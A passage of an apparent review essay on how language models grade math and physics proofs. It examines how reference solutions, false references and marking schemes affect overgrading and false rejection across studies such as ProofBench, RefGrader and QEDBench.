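Two models were exceptions to the general pattern. LearnLM, a model built for teaching, gained little or nothing from the rewriting. Qwen2.5-72B-Math got worse on VtG with each kind of reference and ended up about as accurate as choosing a step at random. On PRM800K, the dataset's reference improved its accuracy, but with the rewritten one its accuracy was back to what it had been without a reference.

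When Qwen rewrote solutions, it often left the first error in place and added false steps later, apparently to reach the reference's final answer. In a manual check of 15 outputs per model, annotators rated about 70% of Qwen's rewritten solutions as correct, compared with at least 93% for every other model. Yet Qwen solved 87.3% of the PRM800K problems by itself, more than any other model.

A VtG problem about counting the kitchens in a space station made up of cylindrical structures shows why a correct reference may be hard to use. The reference reaches the answer in three steps. The solver's solution introduces an unknown, *x*, and takes six steps, the first three of which share no intermediate quantity with the reference. It gives the correct number of kitchens in each structure but omits the total for the station. A model that compares the two solutions line by line will find differences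 from the start, but only the missing total is an error. The rewritten version keeps the solver's approach, which makes the omission easier to see.

Besides matching the method, the rewriting can help locate the first error. If the model copies every correct step and changes only what is wrong, the first line that differs from the original is the first error. The second stage then does little more than compare two texts, because the model did most of the error-finding while rewriting. Some of the gain may therefore come from working in two stages rather than from matching the method. A cleaner test would use a correct solution by the same method, written by someone who had not seen the flawed one.

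Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when a model would locate an error. The strongest predictor was the closeness between the reference and the solution, measured up to the first error, with 17.9% of the total importance. The error's position in the solution accounted for 13.1%, the type of error for 7.2%, and whether the model could solve the problem for only 1.1%. This last figure may be too low, because this way of calculating importance tends to give higher scores to features with many possible values than to yes-or-no ones. But in a separate statistical test, they also found at most a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in its solution.

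The closeness score compares the meaning of words in context, so it reflects wording and level of detail as well as method. The finding therefore fits the kitchen example but can't show that a difference in method caused the failures. Every solution in the experiment was wrong, so the results show only how a reference affects a model's ability to find errors, not how often it leads the model to reject a valid solution.

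### Valid solutions by another method

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask-Before-Detection*, came closer to testing false rejection, using models that are now old. They took 200 grade-school problems with their usual solutions and had GPT-4o produce alternatives. GPT-4o first condensed each solution into a single expression, then rearranged it and explained the new version step by step. A graduate student chose the best of three alternatives for each problem. In one problem, 11 gusts of wind each blow a leaf forward 5 feet, and 11 swirls each blow it back 2 feet. The usual solution calculates 5 × 11 − 2 × 11 = 33. An equivalent alternative would be (5 − 2) × 11.

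The researchers then inserted four types of error into every solution, one at a time, which gave 2,000 cases. A model had to name both the wrong step and the type of error, or report that there was none. The researchers prompted it to accept any reasonable solution.

| Model | Solution | No reference | Usual solution as reference | Matching solution as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Usual | 52.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
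| GPT-4o | Alternative | 43.4% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Usual | 65.2% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Alternative | 55.6% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Usual | 44.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Alternative | 37.2% | 48.8% | 79.4% |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was 9.5 points less accurate at judging alternative solutions than usual ones. The gap grew to 22.2 points when the reference was the usual solution and shrank to 1.7 when the reference used the same method as the solution being judged. Li and colleagues attribute the 9.5-point gap to unfamiliarity, because models were less accurate on solutions to which they assigned lower probability, and the alternatives generally had lower probability. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because harder solutions might also be less probable.

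The reference that used the usual method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the alternatives by 9.9 points, compared with 22.6 on the usual solutions. But the published accuracy combines right and wrong solutions, and there were four wrong ones for every right one. Accuracy could have risen by 17.4 points on wrong solutions and fallen by 20 on right ones, and the combined gain would still be 9.9 points (0.8 × 17.4 − 0.2 × 20 ≈ 9.9). The experiment included correct alternatives, so it could have measured how often GPT-4o wrongly rejected them, but the combined figure doesn't show this.

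The matching references also made the task unusually easy, because each wrong solution was a copy of its reference with an error inserted, and each right solution was presumably identical to its reference. A teacher almost never has a reference that close to a student's work.

In a more realistic version, Li and colleagues had each model write its own reference by turning the solution's steps into questions and answering them from the facts in the problem, without an answer key. GPT-4o gained about 14 points on both kinds of solution, so its gap barely changed, at 9.1 points. Gemini's gap fell from 9.6 points to 3.8. Following the solver's steps evidently helps, but the nearly identical text was probably a large part of why GPT-4o's gap almost disappeared with matching references.

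Real students' proofs provide more direct evidence of false rejection, but no rate. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines 30 submissions for a hard five-part proof question in an undergraduate computer science course on economics and computing. Two teaching assistants, one graduate and one undergraduate, and a grading system built on o3-mini each marked every submission. In the system, two copies of o3-mini chose levels from the marking scheme and a third picked the better choice.

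The two human graders gave the solutions the same quality level in 86.7% of cases. The model agreed with the graduate assistants in 67.3% of cases and with the undergraduates in 62.7%. On the last part of the question, the humans agreed with each other in 93.3% of cases but with the model in only 33.3%.

Mahinpei and colleagues read the disagreements. The model often found a real mistake but marked it more harshly than the assistants did, or took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. It also sometimes compared a submission with the instructor's solution and lowered the mark because the student's approach was very different, even though the prompt stated, partly in capitals, that the student's answer did not have to match. Mahinpei and colleagues don't count these cases, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement they explain.

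The instructor's solution also did no obvious harm overall. In an earlier trial on other problems, adding it to the prompt raised agreement on the quality of long proofs from 35% to 40%. Agreement also rose on submissions without mistakes, from 48% to 52%, though it should have fallen there if false rejections had outweighed the help. These differences are well within the margin of error. Students who attend the same lectures probably mostly use the methods they were taught, so an average over a class could hide a large penalty for the few who don't. Models that learned from many textbooks may depart from the instructor's method more often.

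The same tendency appears outside mathematics. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that compared 624 answers to open-ended questions with references was too strict in 66 cases and too lenient in 5. Most of the 66 occurred where the list of accepted answers was incomplete. A single reference proof is similarly incomplete when a theorem has several proofs.

### Right and false references in physics

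In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave graders deliberately false references to test whether they would copy the mistakes. The 1,151 questions came from British school examinations and university textbooks, and most carried one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers for an earlier study. Three people marked each answer using the correct reference, and their majority vote normally set the human mark.

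Five models then marked the same answers without a reference, with the correct reference and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made each false reference from the correct one by introducing a factor of ten, doubling the main number, flipping a sign, replacing a zero or swapping a multiple-choice option.

The table gives each model's average error, which is the difference between its mark and the human mark as a fraction of the marks available. It also gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the human markers put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

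| Grader | Error, none | Error, right | Error, false | Correlation, none | Correlation, right | Correlation, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
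| Mean mark of all five | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Every grader marked much less accurately with a false reference than with no reference. Every correlation was also lower than without a reference, so Yeadon and colleagues' description of the ranking of answers as intact seems generous. But the graders clearly didn't follow the false references blindly, or the correlations would have fallen much further.

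The effect of a false reference is clearest on the 652 answers that deserved full marks. A grader can only err on these by taking marks away, so the average error is the share of marks lost. With a false reference, this share was between about 29% and 60%, depending on the model, compared with roughly 4% to 12% in the other two settings. In many cases the average mark was close to zero. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave no marks to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

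Some of this copying may have come from the instructions, which changed when a reference was included. With a reference, the models were instructed to mark by comparison with it and to be strict, but also to credit an alternative method that was clearly correct. Without one, they were instructed to assess whether the science was right. A prompt that warned of possible mistakes in the reference might have reduced the copying.

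With the right reference, the overall error in the five models' mean mark fell from 0.127 to 0.083. On answers that deserved full marks, the error was 0.079 without a reference and 0.084 with the right one, so the reference didn't help and may have hurt slightly. All of the improvement therefore came from the other 499 answers, which had something wrong in them, and the published averages imply that the error on those fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

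The right references also reduced the most extreme cases of overmarking. The number of answers that got full marks from all five models but zero from people fell from 13 to 2. The number that got zero from all five models but full marks from people rose from 9 to 12. That rise is too small to prove much, but Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a reference gives the models a stricter template, which can lead them to reject valid answers in another form. Their examples of unfair zeros involve rounding, rough estimates and different wording. One answer gave a difference of 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

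These departures are mild compared with a different proof, and the false references changed a result rather than a method. The false references therefore test whether a model copies the reference. The correct ones test whether a reference helps a model find errors and, more weakly, whether it leads the model to reject correct solutions. The human markers also had the correct reference, so they may have shared some of the models' preference for answers that resembled it.

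### When graders override the reference

Models don't always follow the reference they are given when grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with false ones and tested whether thirteen models still graded by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen false answers, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference because they contradicted what it had learned. With more plausible false answers, its agreement fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5's agreement stayed above 95% in both cases.

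Lee and colleagues count overriding the reference as a failure, because they want judges to follow it even when facts have changed since training. Someone marking mathematics would usually want the judge to override a false reference. The results suggest that a judge does this when it is already confident of the answer. It is less likely to be confident about a lemma in an unfamiliar proof, so it may copy a mistake there more readily than a wrong capital city or chemical symbol.

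More reasoning doesn't reliably keep a model from copying a false reference. In the physics study, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its error with false references from 0.369 to 0.253. But a related DeepSeek model that reasons by default had an error of 0.391, even though it did well without a reference. Lee and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model followed random false references on the science questions 85.2% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 49.3% with it off.

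The risk remains without an official reference, because a grader may compare a solution with its own attempt. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), models answered each question themselves and used that answer as the reference. This helped them reject wrong answers when their own was right, but led them to mark down correct answers when their own was wrong.

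## ProofBench, RefGrader and QEDBench: one marking scheme, several references, or none

Competition graders usually have a reference solution and a *marking scheme*, which lists the steps or results that earn points. The scheme helps graders mark unfinished proofs consistently. But if its writer bases it on a single solution, a solver who made good progress by another route may get no points.

### Points for steps and points for results

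*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical marking scheme, for a problem from the 2025 USAMO. The problem concerns a polynomial of degree *n* whose divisors of degree *k* all have at least one zero coefficient, and the task is to prove that some root isn't real. The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four stages.

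| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
| Show that two of the divisors of degree *n* − 1 lack the same power of *x* | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller divisor has two consecutive zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

Under further rules, a solver who stops after the second stage gets at most 3 points in total, and one who only tries examples or names theorems gets none.

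The scheme accepts two proofs of the last stage because the reference solution contained both. But a solver working towards a proof that never uses consecutive zeros can earn points only for the opening stages or for solving the case *k* = 1.

A grader can give all 7 points to a complete proof by another method, but unfinished proofs are harder to mark. Suppose a scheme for the sum of the first *n* odd numbers follows the inductive proof, with 1 point for the case *n* = 1 and 6 for the inductive step. A solver who almost finishes a proof by the forwards-and-backwards method, but never counts the columns, scores 0, while one who only checks that 1 = 1² scores 1.

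Awarding points for results instead of steps avoids some of this. If a problem asks for the best possible bound, a grader can give partial credit for any valid proof of a weaker bound. Evan Chen's official scheme for a 2024 problem in the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad does this. Experts working with Ma and colleagues noticed that a language model's scheme for the same problem divided the points among the steps of the official solution, and that model-written schemes typically did so.

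### ProofBench: one scheme for each problem

ProofBench is a set of 435 model-written proofs. Ma and colleagues took 145 problems from 2022 to 2025, drawn from six competitions, and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes, using human-written solutions. Experts reviewed these schemes in preparation for ProofBench and judged about 85% of them to be reasonable.

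The experts then marked the proofs from 0 to 7, with instructions to credit valid alternatives to the scheme. Two experts marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The average mark was about 2.4.

Six models marked the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. In the table, error is the average distance between the model's mark and the experts' mark, and bias is the average amount by which the model's mark exceeded theirs.

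| Grader | Error, neither | Error, reference | Error, scheme | Error, both | Bias, neither | Bias, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
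| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.82 |

All six models were least accurate, and too generous, when they had neither document. The scheme helped every model more than the reference did.

Five of the six were more accurate with the scheme alone than with both documents. This may be because the instructions told graders with only the scheme to follow it exactly but let graders with both give equivalent points to other methods. When Ma and colleagues gave o3, Gemini and o4-mini both documents but told them to keep to the scheme, the models' errors were 1.10, 1.23 and 1.27, close to those with the scheme alone. A grader that already has a scheme seems to gain little from the reference.

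o3 graded more accurately when it was free to credit other methods. The strict instructions lowered its marks by an average of 0.3 points. Some of those points may have been for valid work by other methods, but nobody sorted the proofs by method to check. Gemini and o4-mini had been marking too generously, so the strict instructions made their marks more accurate.

### Weak proofs and polished writing

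Most of the extra points went to bad proofs. With neither document, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2. On proofs worth 5 to 7 points, it gave 0.8 fewer than o3 with both documents. Any unsure grader would show some of this pattern, because an error in grading a proof worth 0 or 7 can only move the grade toward the middle of the scale.

The largest disagreements suggest that a grader without the documents can miss fundamental errors when the writing is sophisticated. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs whose marks differed most with and without the documents, and found this kind of hidden error in 80% of them. One proof of a Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some values. o3 gave it 1 point with both documents and the full 7 with neither.

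Proofs by two small models provide further evidence. The experts marked about 70% of these proofs 0, so a grader could only err on them by marking too high. With both documents, o3's average error was 0.49. With neither, it was 1.76, while GPT-4o's was 3.93.

### Valid work that lost marks

The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks by o3, each given with both documents. Its average error was 0.93. It overrated 10.8% of the proofs by more than one point and underrated 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs with large errors in their marks and describe three ways in which sound work lost points:

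- ProofGrader counted mistakes in an abandoned first attempt against a correct final proof.
- It penalised the same flaw twice, by withholding the points for a stage and then applying a general deduction.
- It demanded reasons for trivial steps, or let a small slip invalidate everything after it. In one geometry problem, a mislabelled point in a valid coordinate proof led it to treat all the later relations as unjustified.

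Unusual methods are not on the list, which is mildly reassuring. But the experts had used the same marking schemes as ProofGrader. If a scheme undervalued progress made by a different method and the expert followed it, a low mark from ProofGrader would count as correct.

The experts' marks seem to depend on the particular scheme. o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini wrote new schemes from the same prompt, and to 1.20 when o3 wrote them. With only a reference, the error was 1.33, so changing the scheme removed more than half of the benefit of having one. Ma and colleagues call the original schemes "human" in this comparison, although Gemini had written those too. Part of the scheme's apparent benefit probably comes from o3 dividing the 7 points as the experts did, rather than from understanding the proof better.

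### RefGrader: choosing among several references

A grader with several reference solutions can use the one closest to the proof it is marking. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where people discuss competition problems, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through five steps:

1. It sorts the forum solutions into groups whose main ideas occur in the same order, and picks one solution to represent each group.
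2. It lists the main ideas of the proof it has to mark and finds the representative that matches best.
3. It breaks that reference into two to five main steps, each with smaller sub-steps.
4. It divides 7 points among the main steps and writes rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and gives a mark using the new scheme.

The researchers also tried different ways of dividing the points. One version gives more points to ideas that are hard to think of. Another gives points for milestones, which the solver reaches by proving an intermediate result from the reference solution or an equivalent one. A shorter version finds a matching reference solution but writes no marking scheme.

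They tested these on 90 proofs that Gemini wrote for IMO shortlist problems, and on human-marked proofs from the MathArena website, which various models wrote for 2025 competition problems. The table gives the average error in points out of 7.

| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn grader, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matching reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matching reference and basic scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
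| More points for hard ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Points for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Hard ideas and milestones combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The single-turn grader is a weak baseline. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced errors of about 1.87 and 1.68 on the two sets, so the single-turn grader did worse than a constant guess on both. It almost never gave a mark below 3. But the full method clearly beat the constant guess, and averaging several single-turn marks didn't produce a similar gain.

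As in ProofBench, most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. A matching reference alone barely changed the error on MathArena. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that writes an equally careful scheme from a single official solution, so it is unclear how much having several references to choose from helped.

They also didn't report separate results for proofs by unusual methods. Such proofs could still cause trouble at several points. The matching step must assign a proof to one of the groups, even if none fits. Its first criterion is how many opening ideas agree. Suppose a proof uses ideas B, C and D, in that order. It shares all three with a reference that goes A, B, C, D, but only the first with one that goes B, E, F. The stated rule would match it to the second reference, because the first starts with a different idea.

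The grading instructions allow a different main step if it serves the same purpose as the one in the reference. But the scheme gives partial credit for incomplete steps only along the expected route, so an incomplete alternative step gets no credit even if its central idea is right. The solver of the odd-number problem who forgot to count the columns could still score 0 unless someone on the forum had used the same method.

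The forum solutions may contain mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues treat them as correct, and their grading prompt describes the reference as guaranteed correct. But the sorting prompt has the model keep attempts that may be wrong and choose representatives for brevity, originality and neat typesetting. In the physics experiment with false references, graders readily copied errors, so it would be worth having someone check the representatives.

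### QEDBench: full credit for any complete argument

For QEDBench, the university-level benchmark, Gonzalez and colleagues told their human graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference. They recruited 48 experts and matched them to problems in their own fields. Where possible, two experts marked each proof and a third settled disagreements.

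The general marking scale depends on how serious a proof's flaws are, not on which steps it contains, so it suits any method. A proof with a small oversight gets 0.9, one with an isolated mistake gets 0.75, and one whose early mistake ruins the rest gets 0.25. But the experts also had a version of the scale for each problem, and the one for a problem about paths in a graph describes the top mark in terms of one inductive argument. An expert marking a different proof would have had to ignore that wording. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the marks may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

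Model graders were much more likely to pass a faulty proof than to fail a good one, where a pass means a mark of 0.9 or more.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Faulty proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the other two columns and the experts' pass rate.) Out of every 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 would pass about 128 that the experts had failed and fail about 83 that they had passed. These errors largely cancel, so of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', even though it failed proofs the experts had passed more often than any other model did.

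The direction of the bias depended on the subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's marks in combinatorics averaged 0.36 above the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks averaged 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine steps in standard integrals without an explanation, while the models require these steps to be spelled out. ProofGrader had similar requirements.

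They also attribute DeepSeek-V3's rejection of good proofs to a failure to generalise beyond standard templates. That would mean it wrongly rejects unusual methods, but they don't count how many of the rejected proofs used one. The routine omissions in complex analysis could explain many of the rejections instead.

A second set of schemes deliberately restricted the allowed methods by deducting marks for advanced theorems that a student on the course would have to derive. The model graders mostly did not apply the restriction. Their average mark for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell only from 0.957 to 0.926. The experts were stricter even though they used the general scheme, often deducting 0.5 or more when a proof replaced the central derivation with an advanced theorem. Deciding whether such a proof is incomplete or just uses a different method takes judgement, so graders told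 to accept every valid method can still disagree.

### Overgrading and false rejection together

Overgrading was also common in the study by Ospanov and colleagues. They inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, producing 48 proofs, which two experts marked. Given both a reference and a marking scheme, 18 of 20 model graders overgraded on average, GPT-4o by 3.1 points out of 7.

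Without the two documents, some of the same models became too harsh. DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning went from grading 2.1 points too high to 2.8 points too low, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also switched from overgrading to undergrading. In ProofBench, by contrast, all six models were most generous when given neither document.

The difference may come from how the researchers made the proofs. Each is largely a copy of the reference with some errors added, so a grader that looks for passages matching the reference will find most of them. A grader without a scheme may give almost no marks because of a serious error, even though the scheme would have given credit for the rest of the proof. Overgrading therefore seems to depend a good deal on the proofs and the instructions, not just on the model.

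Ospanov and colleagues offer a partial remedy called MABGrader. A model writes an argument for each mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the arguments seem and makes more attempts at the promising marks. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average overgrading from about 1.4 points to 0.3. But Qwen3.5-27B went from 1.8 points too high to 1.0 too low, so correcting overgrading can cause undergrading.

Every proof in this test began as the reference solution, so the test does not show how graders treat proofs that use a different method. The results are good evidence of overgrading, but they do not show that graders rarely reject correct proofs.

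Both errors can come from looking for the expected outline, which makes grading too generous to bad proofs that have it and too harsh on good proofs that don't. ProofGrader overrated some proofs whose sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. The experts who reviewed the model-written schemes for Ma and colleagues complained most about points given for merely stating a lemma or formula, and also that partial credit followed the official route.

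An average can hide harsh marks. Suppose that, of 100 proofs, 60 are weak and get 1.5 points too many, 10 contain valid work by another method and get 3 too few, and 30 get the right mark. The average bias is (60 × 1.5 − 10 × 3) / 100, or +0.6, so the grader looks slightly generous even though it gave all 10 proofs that used another method 3 points too few.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Error that remains |
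|---|---|---|
| Several references | Collecting and checking solutions, then two model calls per proof in RefGrader | A new method gets the nearest reference, even if none fits |
| A scheme for the solver's route | A correct solution and a scheme for each route | The scheme may build in the solver's mistake |
| No reference or scheme | One model call per proof | Weak proofs get too many points |
| Expert adjudication | At least 44 minutes per proof in QEDBench | Experts disagree or follow a narrow scheme |

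Using several reference solutions makes most sense for well-known competition problems, because people have already published solutions by different methods. RefGrader can sort these solutions and write the marking schemes once, then reuse the schemes for every proof. A research problem may have only one known solution, leaving no others to choose from.

Writing a scheme for the solver's own route would also deal with new methods, but someone first has to complete the argument correctly. A model given this task may preserve the error it is supposed to find, as Qwen2.5-72B-Math often did when it rewrote flawed solutions for Srivatsa and colleagues. Separate schemes also make partial marks hard to compare, because three points for a lemma on one route may represent much more progress than three points on another. Awarding points for results takes less effort, because one scheme can cover several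 routes, but it works only when different methods prove comparable intermediate results.

Removing the reference and scheme prevents a grader from copying their method, but its grades can still favor familiar methods. It also makes partial-credit grades much less accurate. Accuracy may fall less for a simple verdict, since Mahdavi and colleagues found that even their single-turn grader separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. That result may not hold for proofs with subtle gaps, because GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the faulty proofs in QEDBench even with a detailed scheme.

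Expert adjudication handles unusual proofs best, but it takes by far the most labour of the remedies. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs. It would be less work to add a "none of these" option to the matching step and send only the proofs in that category to experts. If that were a tenth of the proofs, the experts would need about 100 hours at the same average speed, though unusual proofs would probably take longer. Some proofs would still be falsely matched to a reference, so the experts should also mark a random sample of the rest. If they recorded whether each proof used the reference's method, the sample would also give a false rejection rate for other methods, which none of these four studies reports.
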